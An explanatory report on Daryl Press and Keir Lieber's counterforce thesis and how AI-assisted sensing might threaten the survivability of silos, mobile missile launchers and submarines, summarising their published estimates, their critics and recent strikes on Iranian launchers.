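# Daryl Press's counterforce argument in debates over AI and strategic stability

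## What do Lieber and Press argue, and what part does AI play in it?

Daryl Press, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, and Keir Lieber, of Georgetown University, argue that more accurate weapons and better sensors are making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy in a first strike. They published an early version of the argument in 2006 and a much fuller one, "The New Era of Counterforce", in the journal *International Security* in spring 2017. They later reworked that article as the third chapter of their book *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). AI is a small part of their argument, but analysts of military AI draw on that argument, or on similar reasoning, when they ask whether machines could find the missiles and submarines that nuclear states rely on hiding, and whether the fear of that could make nuclear war more likely.

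Nuclear deterrence works by threatening devastating retaliation, but a state will expect retaliation only if some of its victim's weapons can survive its attack. Strategists call those surviving weapons the second-strike force. Counterforce attacks aim to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them, and survivability is how likely a nuclear force is to remain able to retaliate after such an attack. Press (2023) argues in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter from a Tokyo symposium, that physics has long favoured the defender. Nuclear weapons are small enough to hide, hard to stop in flight, and so destructive that an attacker who misses even a few may face catastrophe.

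Analysts call a situation strategically stable when no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first, in peace or in a crisis. Press (2019) argues in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, an essay on nuclear command systems, that stability depends on each side being confident that it could absorb a disarming strike and still carry out its essential nuclear operations, and that its adversary knows this. A state that loses this confidence may build more weapons, keep them on higher alert, or disperse them and give local commanders the means to fire. It may also adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. These steps all make the arsenal safer from attack, but they also make an accidental or unauthorised war more likely.

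Military planners protect an arsenal in three ways. They reinforce it (hardening), for instance by putting missiles in concrete silos. They hide it (concealment) by using mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles and move around to survive, and ballistic missile submarines, which carry long-range nuclear missiles and survive by staying undetected. They also keep many weapons of several kinds in many places (redundancy). Lieber and Press argue that gains in accuracy and sensing are eroding the protection these methods used to provide. Accurate weapons can destroy hardened targets, better sensing makes hidden forces easier to find, and arms reductions since the Cold War have reduced redundancy.

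In their 2017 article, Lieber and Press also dispute the view, held by many scholars, that nuclear weapons make their owners fundamentally secure. Scholars who hold this view have to explain why nuclear states still race for arms and allies, as great powers always did. Lieber and Press argue that the stalemate between nuclear rivals is reversible. An arsenal that is safe today may not be safe in twenty years, so competition remains a sensible policy.

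### Accuracy and the missile silo

A silo can withstand a nearby nuclear explosion but not a very close one, so its safety depends on how far away the warhead lands. Accuracy is usually measured by the median miss distance, the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. By Press's account, the best American ballistic missile of the mid-1980s had a median miss of 183 metres, and by 2010 the average was down to between 90 and 120. A new fuse has since had roughly the same effect as cutting the median miss to 60 metres. The fuse compares the warhead's actual path with the planned one and adjusts the height of the explosion, without steering the warhead. It lowers the explosion if the warhead would otherwise burst short of the target and raises it if the warhead would burst beyond it.

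In *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*, their 2018 summary of the argument for physicists, Lieber and Press convert these distances into probabilities. The best American land-based missile had a 54% chance of destroying a Soviet silo with one warhead in 1985, and better guidance had raised that to about 75% by 2018. For submarine-launched missiles, the chance rose from under 10% to about 80%. Their May 2017 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, gives a rise from 9% to about 90% but omits the assumptions behind it. The 80% figure is safer to use because it also appears in Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017), a news report on the article before its publication. By either figure, submarine-launched missiles that were once useful only against cities and other soft targets can now be used against silos, which has added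 hundreds of warheads to the American counterforce arsenal.

Planners would send more than one warhead to each silo. Press estimates that two warheads from Minuteman III missiles, the American land-based missile, had a 79% chance of destroying a silo in 1985 and have about a 96% chance now. He assumes a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, a 335-kiloton warhead, a median miss distance of 183 metres in 1985 and 120 metres now, and no new fuse.

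The arithmetic is short. If each warhead has a chance *p* of destroying the silo, and one warhead's failure makes the other's no more likely, then both fail with probability (1 − *p*)². At 54% that is 0.46 × 0.46, or about 0.21, which gives the 79%. Of 200 silos, 42 would survive, the same number that Lieber and Press report for a 1985 strike. At 96%, eight would survive. (A 96% success rate for two warheads requires 80% for each. The 75% in the 2018 summary yields 94%, and leaves twelve or thirteen silos.)

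| Chance per warhead | Silos left of 200 after two warheads each | After three each |
|---|---|---|
| 54% (land-based missile, 1985) | 42.3 | 19.5 |
| 75% (land-based missile, 2018) | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| 80% (submarine-launched missile, 2018) | 8.0 | 1.6 |

In 1985 attackers could not achieve the results in the last column because of fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion interferes with the next. Radiation, heat and blast destroy or deflect any warhead that follows too closely, so attackers must leave three to five seconds between arrivals. But an explosion low enough to destroy a silo also throws up debris, which forms a cloud of dust over the target after six to eight seconds. A warhead falling at great speed cannot get through that cloud, and the heavier particles take about twenty minutes to settle. Attackers therefore have time to land a second warhead before the cloud forms, but hardly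 ever a third.

Greater accuracy loosens this limit by reducing near misses, in which a warhead explodes close enough to raise a dust cloud but too far away to destroy the silo. The dust then shields the silo from later warheads. A hit also raises dust, but the silo is already destroyed, and a missile that malfunctions on the way raises none. Lieber and Press calculate that near misses have virtually disappeared, leaving only hits and malfunctions, so a third warhead can make up for two that malfunctioned.

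Lieber and Press go further and say that a strike in 2018 with two warheads per silo could destroy all 200. Multiplication alone would leave eight or twelve intact. The other improvements they list, such as the new fuse and the ability to reassign a failed missile's target to a reserve missile within minutes, presumably account for the rest. They do not know whether American war plans include reassigning targets this way.

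Lieber and Press say these numbers come from a targeting model, which is better at showing a trend than at measuring any real arsenal. The model leaves out the attackers' skill, the quality of their intelligence, and the possibility that the victim launches on warning, leaving the silos empty. It also favors the attacker by treating each warhead's chance of success as independent of the others. If planners have a silo's position wrong, or if the silo is stronger than they think, a second and third warhead will tend to fail along with the first. The model also omits conventional weapons, and including them would make the defender's position worse.

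Whether eight surviving silos are enough to deter an attack is debatable. Press describes a long dispute between theorists who think even a small chance of losing a couple of cities will deter almost anyone and others who want retaliation assured against an enraged enemy in the middle of a war. On the first view, the fall from 42 silos to eight changes little. Press points out that nearly every nuclear state has built its forces on the second view. China was the exception for years, but it is now moving the same way.

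Greater accuracy also means that an attack kills fewer people, which may make leaders less reluctant to launch one. The distance at which an explosion destroys a hard target grows with the cube root of its yield, so a missile twice as accurate needs only an eighth of the yield. Press says that American accuracy has doubled twice since 1985, and calculates that the required yield has fallen to a sixty-fourth. But his own figures, which show the typical miss shrinking from 183 metres to about 60, imply roughly a threefold gain in accuracy and a yield about a twenty-eighth as large, which is still a very large reduction. Smaller warheads can also explode high enough to cause little or no fallout, and conventional weapons may eventually be able to destroy the same targets. Lieber and Press (2016) had already asked how deterrence would work once using a nuclear weapon no longer meant suicide and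 mass slaughter.

History gives reason for caution about this argument. Jan Ludvik of Charles University in Prague, reviewing the 2017 article, notes that it has always been doubtful whether small nuclear arsenals could survive an attack, and that stronger enemies have more than once considered destroying them, but none has done so. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, credits conventional deterrence above all, and also alliances, norms and geography, and better odds of destroying silos do not remove any of these restraints.

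### Sensing and the hidden weapon

Accuracy is useless against a weapon the attacker cannot find. Lieber and Press think the changes in sensing probably matter more than those in accuracy, but they admit that unclassified models capture the changes in sensing less well.

In his 2023 chapter Press lists five trends. First, more kinds of platform carry sensors. The Cold War's satellites, aircraft, submarines and seabed microphones have been supplemented by aerial and underwater drones, devices left on the ground and cyber spying. Second, sensors detect more kinds of signal, from vapours leaking out of a building to the tremor of a passing vehicle. Third, they perform better, and many now stay in place, so a drone circling outside an enemy's airspace can provide a continuous stream of data instead of the snapshots a satellite once provided. Fourth, computers can process far more of the resulting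 data, and Press includes AI in this trend. The fifth, quantum sensing, is mostly still to come. Experts disagree about how hard quantum sensors will be to build, though Press reports that even the doubters expect fairly mature systems in roughly a decade.

Lieber and Press support the sensing half of their argument with one worked case. Using commercial mapping software, they estimated how much of North Korea's road network the United States could watch with three kinds of equipment: radar satellites, which can see at night and through cloud; drones flying outside the country's airspace; and stealthy drones inside it. The satellites could image the roads around North Korean missile bases at least every 90 minutes. The drones could watch the whole road network continuously and indefinitely. The estimate is conservative in that it leaves out ordinary photographic satellites, ground sensors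 and the satellites of American allies.

But Lieber and Press measured only radar coverage of roads. Even when radar can see a road, an analyst still has to recognise a launcher on it, tell it apart from a lorry and follow it until a weapon arrives. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist on North Korea's weapons, told Inside Science in 2017 that the difficulty was combining a huge quantity of data very reliably and getting it in time to the people who would act on it. He also expected the North Koreans to find countermeasures.

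Ludvik also points to a footnote in which Lieber and Press concede that they cannot apply their North Korea result directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. He thinks a reader could easily overestimate how exposed mobile launchers are. This matters a good deal for the thesis as a whole, because its one detailed study of concealment concerns a small country, where hiding is hardest.

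Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald, two physicists at MIT, made this point in a letter about the 2018 summary. They accepted the accuracy figures but thought their importance was limited, because only the United States and Russia kept a significant share of their weapons in silos. The argument therefore had to rest on sensors, and there they found only trends that favoured the side doing the searching. They wrote that evasion tactics, electronic warfare and anti-satellite weapons will improve too, and that without comparing the two sides, nobody can say which will gain.

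In reply, Lieber and Press noted that many states keep aircraft and mobile missiles in hardened shelters and command their forces from hardened bunkers, so accurate weapons threaten more than silos. They agreed that countermeasures can work, and expected rich states to manage them better than poor ones. They added that mobile missile crews once had little to fear deep inside their own country, but must now time their movements to avoid a growing number of radar satellites. This is a fair account of why hiding now takes more work, but it does not include the comparison that Carr and MacDonald asked for.

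Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas raised a separate objection about submarines in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), a letter to *International Security*. They wrote that the 2017 article had no technically valid basis for its judgement about the American submarine fleet. Lieber and Press had relied partly on accounts of how the United States used better listening devices and data processing to track Soviet submarines in the Cold War, and had assumed that similar advances would again make submarines easier to find. Snyder and Pelopidas argue that this assumption presupposes the conclusion and ignores physical limits. In their view, a proper assessment would begin with the greatest distance at which a listener could detect an American missile submarine. That distance depends on how much noise the submarine makes, and they cite an estimate of 90 to 110 decibels for the Ohio class in the 1980s.

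Lieber and Press had answered a similar complaint from the physicist Alvin Saperstein in 2018 by saying that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and that a new American submarine must evade whatever sensors Russia and China develop over the next thirty or forty years. Their caution is reasonable for anyone designing a fleet to last that long, but it is thin evidence about present-day submarines. Ludvik, who is friendlier to the thesis, says much the same. He notes that, because of secrecy, Lieber and Press can show how vulnerable submarines were and might become, but not how vulnerable they are now.

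### Where AI comes in

AI became part of the argument gradually. In their 2018 summary, Lieber and Press mention it once, along with data processing and communication, as a product of the computer revolution that makes nuclear forces more vulnerable. It is not among the five sensing trends they list there. By 2019 Press had added a sixth trend, the use of AI to help sift streams of data and identify targets. In the 2023 chapter he combines AI and computer processing power into one trend, which he introduces with "perhaps most importantly".

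Press gives AI the narrow role of helping to sort raw intelligence and pick out concealed and moving targets from background noise. He expects it to improve as processors speed up and developers train it on more recordings of how submarines and mobile missiles look and sound. He notes that early algorithms were easy to fool, and that experts disagree about whether AI might aid deception as well as detection. Even the sceptics, he says, concede that nuclear commanders will feel less sure that their weapons are safe. If he is right about that, AI could destabilise a nuclear rivalry without finding a launcher, because he defines stability by what each side believes about its own forces.

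In the chapter, Press does not measure what AI adds. He gives no detection rate and does not compare a search with AI to one without it. The accuracy figures and the North Korean study do not rely on AI either. He thinks that probably none of the trends will be transformative alone, and the danger he describes comes from their combination, with missile defences ready to intercept the few weapons that survive a first strike.

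Press objects to critics who test each new sensor separately and find it inadequate, because the United States, he writes, hunts mobile targets with systems of sensors. It studies an adversary's routes and habits in peacetime, places sensors at the points that matter, and practises tracking on real patrols. The obvious place for AI in such a system is sensor fusion, which combines data from several kinds of sensor to detect, identify and follow a target. Press's objection has some force, but it also makes the thesis hard to check. He says that nobody outside a few Pentagon offices can measure the balance precisely at any given moment, and he claims to know only its direction. These are his views as of 2023.

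### What follows for policy

Lieber and Press conclude that further cuts to nuclear arsenals may make war more likely. During the Cold War, equal reductions were fairly safe because only nuclear weapons could destroy silos, and each silo took more than one. Suppose two rivals each have 400 silos with one warhead in each, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. An attacker that fires everything leaves 200 silos standing. If both sides cut to 200 silos, an attacker still leaves half. This protection weakens once conventional missiles can also destroy silos, because a treaty on nuclear weapons reduces the number of targets without limiting the conventional missiles aimed at them.

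Press does not think deterrence is failing. He argues that a state can still build a secure force without launch on warning, and without a build-up large enough to start an arms race, if it mixes hardened and mobile weapons. An attacker must then solve several problems at once, and the hunt for mobile missiles may take long enough to reveal the rest of the attack. A state with such a force can also assess an ambiguous warning calmly. He would keep the American combination of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, and ideally add mobile missiles. He thinks relying on submarines alone is a gamble, because a state may get no sign that an enemy has learned to track them.

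Lieber and Press see both benefits and dangers in American counterforce weapons. Such weapons might deter a country like North Korea from using its nuclear arsenal during a conventional war, or limit the damage if it did. They might also set off arms races and push rivals to deploy their forces in riskier ways. Lieber and Press lean towards building them. The United States wants the same sensors and precision weapons for conventional war and will have them anyway, so they think nuclear restraint would gain it little.

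Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton University, thinks the argument itself does harm. In *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"*, von Hippel (2017) writes that claiming the United States could disarm Russia or China feeds the paranoia of worst-case analysts in those countries and makes accidental nuclear war more likely. A government that believes a surprise attack is possible has a reason to launch on warning, and warnings are sometimes false. In 1983 the Soviet warning system misidentified sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and in 1995 the Russian system misidentified a scientific rocket launched off Norway as a missile fired from a submarine. A missile from those waters would reach Moscow in about ten minutes, which leaves even less time to judge whether such an alarm is real. Russian officers who think an American first strike is possible are more likely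 to believe the next false alarm.

Von Hippel cites the Kennedy administration's message to Moscow in 1961 that American satellites had found the Soviet Union far behind in long-range missiles. He says this drove Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba. But that message came from a government, and the gap was real. The episode shows the danger of having a counterforce advantage and advertising it, and is weaker evidence of how a journal article affects planners who can work out missile accuracy for themselves.

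Press largely agrees with von Hippel that fear of a disarming strike leads to higher alert levels and escalation, but they favor different policies. Von Hippel would have the United States renounce first use of nuclear weapons, give up launch on warning and pre-emptive strikes, and end the president's sole power to order a launch. Lieber and Press, with North Korea in mind, want to keep the ability to destroy an enemy's weapons before it can fire them.

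## Could AI make mobile missiles easy to find and destroy?

Watching the roads, as in Lieber and Press's North Korean study, is only part of destroying a mobile launcher. An attacker also has to learn in peacetime how the launcher usually operates, detect a vehicle that might be it, confirm that it is, track it, and hit it before it drives away. The attacker has to do this for nearly every launcher at about the same time. AI could help a great deal with searching and sorting. It helps less with the strike, which depends largely on how far the weapon has to fly.

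### From peacetime habits to a confirmed target

Much of the public evidence about hunting mobile missiles comes from the Cold War. In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a road-mobile intercontinental missile, and that July the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to attack such targets. The political scientists Long and Green (2015) report in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that the programme had to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75% of the Soviet force.

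The SS-25 weighed more than 100 tons, so only certain roads could carry it. It travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a supply vehicle with a field kitchen and at least one security vehicle, and the crews probably used radio to communicate with each other and with headquarters. American satellites could trace a signal to an area several kilometres across. Reading the message could reveal far more. If a crew reported that it had reached "Location XYZ", analysts would not know at first where that was, but once they had matched the name to a launch site, every later report of that name would reveal the crew's exact position. Analysts need a long time to build up this kind of knowledge.

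Long and Green argue that mobile missiles were much more exposed than scholars believed. Their evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive because most of the record is still secret. For example, censors blacked out two pages on the subject in an official history of American codebreaking. The United States cancelled the stealthy drone meant to follow the launchers in real time.

AI could learn such routines faster and from more kinds of data. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, compares the task to car insurance. He explains that American insurers give a discount to drivers who install a phone app that records where and how they drive. The insurer can then build a pattern detailed enough to tell whether a parent or a teenager is at the wheel. Bracken thinks AI, combined with hacked phones, drones and sensors in space, can now track mobile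 targets in a similar way.

But the driver installs the app willingly, while a missile crew can leave its phones behind. The crew can also mislead whoever is watching. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018), two researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, write that an adversary can corrupt an AI system's training data by choosing its behaviour to set a false precedent. A missile force could, for example, drive one set of routes in peacetime and keep another for war.

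AI is most clearly useful for detection, which involves a huge amount of data. Israeli satellites photographed Iran more than 50,000 times during the 2026 war, well over 1,000 times a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel took 50,000 satellite photos of Iran in Operation Roaring Lion*. Human analysts would struggle to search that many images in time to hit a moving vehicle, so software that picks out the few worth a second look is valuable even if it makes mistakes.

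Even an accurate sensor can produce mostly false alarms, because launchers are much rarer than other vehicles. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among 100,000 vehicles, and a sensor with AI software recognises 99% of the launchers but mistakes 1% of the other vehicles for launchers. It would find 99 launchers on average but also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real.

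A second sensor of the same quality, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, cuts the false alarms to about 10 if both must agree. But every launcher now has to show up on both sensors, which happens 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99), so the attacker misses about two. The chance of finding all 100 is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%. Other rules give different results:

| When the attacker treats a vehicle as a launcher | False alarms | Launchers missed, on average | Chance of finding all 100 |
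|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor flags it | 999 | 1 | 37% |
| Two sensors both flag it | 10 | 2 | 13% |
| Either of two sensors flags it | 1,988 | 0.01 | 99% |
| At least two of three sensors flag it | 30 | 0.03 | 97% |

The last row supports Press's complaint that critics test sensors one at a time, since three good sensors together do far better than one excellent sensor. But the calculation assumes that the sensors' mistakes are unrelated, and a defender can cause them to make the same mistake. A good decoy copies a launcher's shape, heat and radio signals, so it may fool all three sensors at once. With 200 such decoys on the roads, the attacker has 230 false targets instead of 30. A tunnel hides a launcher from both cameras and radar, so if ten launchers are in tunnels, adding another camera will not find them. Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*,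 also mention that an adversary can sometimes trick an AI system just by changing a vehicle's paint.

After finding a launcher, the attacker has to track it. If the launcher passes behind a hill or under trees, the attacker has to find it again and check that it is the same vehicle. Sensor fusion helps because one sensor can take over when another loses sight of the target, and software can use a road map to work out where the launcher could have gone. The American military built an early system of this kind in Iraq. It combined phone signals intercepted by ground antennas, aircraft and satellites to locate insurgents while they were still talking. Long and Green think it would work equally well on the signals of a missile unit.

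### Hitting a launcher before it moves

The United States tried to use AI against Soviet mobile launchers in the late 1980s. The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment (SAPE) used expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists. The systems were meant to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans for B-2 bomber crews. Missiles are faster than bombers, but planners had to retarget them quickly. Long and Green cite a 1988 analysis which found that the Air Force could cut the retargeting time for ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. In that time, before any missile is launched, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about eight kilometres.

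Faster computers can shorten the planning of a strike, but not the missile's flight. During a ten-minute flight, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres per hour could travel up to 6.7 kilometres in any direction, so the attacker would have to consider an area of about 140 square kilometres. For a two-minute flight, the area is under six square kilometres. On open ground, a flight five times as long makes the area 25 times as large, though roads and rough ground rule out much of the area in either case.

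Geist and Lohn report results from a RAND model that includes this problem. Even if the attacker knows exactly where a launcher is at the start, covering it from ten minutes away takes three 475-kiloton W88 warheads or five 100-kiloton W76 warheads. Both are American submarine-launched weapons. Accurate nuclear cruise missiles launched from nearby could cover it with one or two warheads. If the flight lasts only a few minutes, even conventional weapons might be enough.

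This makes where weapons are based as important as AI. In the example above, an attacker that requires two sensors to agree has about 108 targets, 98 of them real. At three W88s per target, it needs 324 warheads. Better AI might find the last two launchers and remove the ten false alarms, but the attacker would still need 300. Moving cruise missiles close to the launchers would reduce the number to between 100 and 200 without any improvement in the AI, and might allow a non-nuclear attack, which is easier to threaten.

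Moving weapons that close is dangerous because the defender may see them arrive and conclude that it must use its missiles or lose them. The attacker is under pressure too, since its chance to strike may last only minutes. Geist and Lohn suggest that rivals could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance from each other's launchers, and check that they do. That seems more practical than limiting AI, since inspectors can count missiles far more easily than they can judge what a rival's software can do.

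The model comes from unpublished work by two of Geist and Lohn's RAND colleagues, so outsiders cannot check its assumptions. It could also become outdated if weapons can receive new information during flight or find the launcher themselves as they arrive, because they would then have a much smaller area to cover. Geist and Lohn thought in 2018 that such weapons would need extremely sophisticated guidance, and AI could help with guidance too.

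### The fear of being found

RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017 on how AI might affect nuclear war by 2040. Each drew 15 to 19 people, including AI researchers, nuclear specialists and officials. Geist and Lohn sort their views into three groups. "Complacents" thought that tracking launchers and similar tasks would remain too hard for AI, because the data would be too poor and decoys too good. "Alarmists" expected AI to make existing nuclear forces vulnerable, or at least make them seem so. "Subversionists" thought that adversaries could trick the AI, which might calm a rivalry or inflame it. A state has less to fear if it can fool its enemy's tracking system, but it may be tempted to attack if it thinks it can fool the enemy's warning system.

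Some workshop participants who knew more about AI expected less from it than nuclear specialists did. At the second workshop, a group made up mainly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included an expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these networks, one neural network learns to make fakes that another cannot detect, and the group expected states to hide their launchers with similar methods. Participants in the third workshop proposed the simpler approach of attacking the sensors and communications instead of the AI.

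Geist and Lohn conclude that AI can be dangerous even without finding the launchers. It may work "just well enough to feed uncertainty". A state cannot see how well its rival's tracking system performs, so it may fear that its launchers can be found and fire first in a crisis. They expect the risk to be highest just after a new capability appears, when nobody yet understands its limits, and to fall later. They also worry that leaders may place too much trust in AI that advises them during a crisis. But they think AI might make early warning more reliable and so reduce the risk of war by mistake.

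Russia is their main example of what such fear can do. Around 2000, they write, Moscow planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile ones. It later began work on the Sarmat, a new large silo-based missile, apparently because it had come to doubt that the mobile missiles would survive. But Sarmat silos are unlikely to survive an attack without active defences, which pushes Russia towards launch on warning. This account infers Russia's motives, and Moscow was also worried about American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons. The example shows that a state may react to a threat before anyone has demonstrated it, but not that Russia was reacting to AI.

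Press makes much the same point about confidence, but Geist and Lohn do not cite him or Lieber, and their argument parallels the Lieber–Press thesis rather than applying it. They credit Long and Green for the Cold War history, and their reference list also includes an earlier article by Bracken.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, discuss the thesis by name and doubt it. They attribute to Lieber and Press the claim that robotics and AI could allow real-time tracking of nuclear forces, which gives AI a larger role than the pair's 2018 summary did. They think the thesis assumes that the attacker's sensors and data links will be working when the attack begins. That is plausible in a surprise attack, but less so if the enemy has spent weeks of conventional war jamming and destroying them. They also question whether frequent satellite passes and drones are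 enough to track missile crews who are trying to deceive the attacker.

They write that AI may process the data faster, but an attacker still has to find and follow all of a country's mobile launchers, reliably and in time to strike. They think even a small chance that one weapon survives could deter an attack. But they agree with Geist and Lohn that a state may behave differently in a crisis if it merely believes its arsenal is vulnerable. Horowitz (2026) has since argued that the less confidence states have in their second-strike forces, the more likely they are to adopt AI in ways that could speed up escalation.

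### Hiding with AI

Carr and MacDonald had asked for a comparison of searching with hiding. In their reply, Lieber and Press cited a 1976 article in which John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin tried to calm fears of a disarming strike by listing the breakthroughs it would first require. Lieber and Press say that all of these have now happened. If so, an important reason for confidence has gone, but the list covers only improvements that help the attacker, so it does not provide the comparison Carr and MacDonald asked for.

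Geist later argued the other side in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). He argues that no system can have complete awareness of the battlefield, because it has to reason from uncertain evidence, which the enemy can make worse. In a review of the same title, Karadeniz (2025) describes what Geist calls "fog-of-war machines", which combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. If they work, AI could help nuclear deterrence survive, according to the summary of Geist's view in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

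Deception helps the defender because doubt about even a few targets may stop a cautious government from attacking. But the defender cannot be sure its decoys are working, because an enemy that has learned to recognise them will keep that secret. Fog-of-war machines might therefore make a first strike less attractive without making the defender feel safe. And if Lieber and Press are right that countermeasures favour rich countries, Geist's argument is more reassuring for Russia and China than for North Korea.

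An earlier study, *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Bracken 2020), treats the contest as one between two whole systems. The United States builds a chain of sensors, software and weapons to find North Korean missiles, North Korea builds a system to hide them, and each adapts to the other. Bracken expects tracking to improve rapidly because many kinds of sensor, from drones and satellites to hacked computers and informants, will make repeated contact with the target. He thinks that no single technology would be enough, and that AI would be needed to direct the sensors, extract targets from the data and pass them to the weapons. Comparing whole systems is the right approach, but Bracken describes the two sides without measuring them, and the programmes involved are secret.

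Press says no country has ever dispersed its whole mobile force, but a government might do so in a crisis to show resolve. A rival that could track the missiles might then strike first. He thinks Pakistan and North Korea have been slow to see this danger.

### Launcher hunts in Iraq and Iran

During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed kill. Long and Green consider this a misleading precedent. American intelligence had not mapped the Scuds' launch sites and hiding places before the war. The crews took their orders by landline and courier, which left little to intercept. A Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, and the aircraft hunting it carried conventional bombs, which have to land much closer to their target than a nuclear warhead does. Pilots also took fewer risks than they would have against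 missiles that could destroy American cities. Long and Green add that newer stealth drones could track launchers in real time over countries with weak air defences, such as Iran.

Two wars have since tested part of that claim. In June 2025, Israeli aircraft hit Iranian launchers as they left underground bases and struck the tunnel entrances to trap the missiles still inside. *Shallow Ramparts* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2025) attributes this success to Israel's control of the air. That fits the RAND model, since an aircraft already overhead can strike before a launcher has gone far.

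The results were less clear in 2026, when the United States joined Israel in a longer campaign. On 12 March Israeli officials said they had destroyed about two-thirds of Iran's launchers, but a week of heavy strikes had barely changed the total, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. In early April American intelligence estimated that about half the launchers were intact, while Israeli officials thought only a quarter were operational, as Ynet's *US intelligence* reported. The estimates differ partly because the American one included launchers that strikes had buried but not destroyed, according to Kogan (2026), in *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact*, while the Israeli one left them out.

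An attack that buries a launcher stops it from firing for a while, which may be all the attacker needs in a short war. In Iran, the effect did not last. By early May, American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iran could again reach most of its missile sites and launchers, including 30 of 33 sites along the Strait of Hormuz, according to a New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Later that month, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, still put Iran's losses at about half its launchers and noted that the attacks had reduced its rate of fire.

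The American television station KQ2 reported that, according to CNN's sources, Iranian crews had made their launchers hard to track by firing and then moving. An analyst quoted in The New Arab's *Battered, not broken* was reminded of the Scuds. None of these counts separates the contribution of AI from that of aircraft, satellites and spies. They show how hard the last launchers are to destroy, even for two advanced air forces attacking a country that had lost most of its air defences. A nuclear attacker could use less exact locations, but it would have minutes instead of weeks to destroy the launchers.

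## Could AI make submarines easy to find?

Submarines are the hardest test of the Lieber–Press thesis. A mobile launcher needs roads that can carry it, but an American missile submarine can hide anywhere in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Radar and light penetrate seawater poorly, so hunters rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick 2025) cites the 2009 collision of a British and a French missile submarine in the Atlantic as a sign of how hard such boats are to detect, even from another submarine. An attacker also has to find nearly all of an enemy's submarines, because a single surviving boat can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

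### The Soviet precedent

Press answers by pointing to the American trailing of Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, did the trailing. If they detected a missile submarine as it left port, they did not have to search the ocean for it. They followed it with passive sonar, which listens without making a sound. Passive sonar gives the direction of a noise but no reliable distance, so the attack submarine has to keep manoeuvring to work out where its target is. To keep this up for long, it must be able to outpace the target while staying quiet. American submarines could do this because they were far better than the Soviet ones.

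Press worries that the Soviet Union often did not know whether it was winning or losing the contest. He calls submarines "fail-deadly" because a few breakthroughs by an enemy can turn the safest part of an arsenal into the most exposed, and the owner may see no sign of it. According to a 1972 CIA assessment that Stefanick cites, the Soviet navy knew of American proposals to trail its missile submarines and expected to meet Western boats on the routes to the open sea. But it could know about these efforts without knowing how often they succeeded. Press therefore advises governments not to "fall in love with submarines".

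Saperstein argued in 2018 that, given the known laws of physics, nothing Lieber and Press described could stop the existing submarine force from retaliating, but he offered no calculation. Lieber and Press replied with the Soviet case, and added that Russian and Chinese submarines face a greater problem than American ones because the United States leads in undersea warfare. The Soviet case shows that physics does not protect every submarine, but their reply only partly answers Saperstein, who was defending a much quieter fleet.

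The United States would also struggle to repeat its success. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, thinks the country is very unlikely to regain its old advantage in quietness over Russia or to gain a similar one over China. The United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022. In 2021 an American general told Congress that one of Russia's new submarines was nearly as quiet as America's. As Ludvik noted, secrecy limits all such judgements to old data. The Pentagon cleared Stefanick's article for publication, so the article was unlikely to reveal a recent breakthrough.

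### How long a search would take

Stefanick calculates how long an attacker would need to find missile submarines that had already slipped away. In his example, ten attack submarines search for five missile submarines in three million square kilometres of sea, roughly the area he assumes Russia or China would use for its missile submarines. Each attack submarine moves at 10 kilometres an hour and hears anything within 10 kilometres on either side, so it sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour. The attacker knows which fifth of the area each missile submarine is in and sends two attack submarines there.

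Two hunters need about 63 days to sweep their fifth of the search area. If the target stayed still, they would be certain to find it by then. A moving target may enter water they have already searched, so the chance of finding it within *t* days is roughly 1 − e^(−*t*/63). That is 61% after 60 days and about 95% after 180. The chance of finding all five targets is about 9% after 60 days and 77% after 180.

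AI would help mainly by letting the hunters hear further. Longer ranges in the same formula give these results:

| Detection range | All five found within 60 days, in 3 million km² | Same search in 30 million km² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 9% | under 0.001% |
| 12 km | 15% | 0.002% |
| 20 km | 45% | 0.02% |
| 40 km | 90% | 0.3% |

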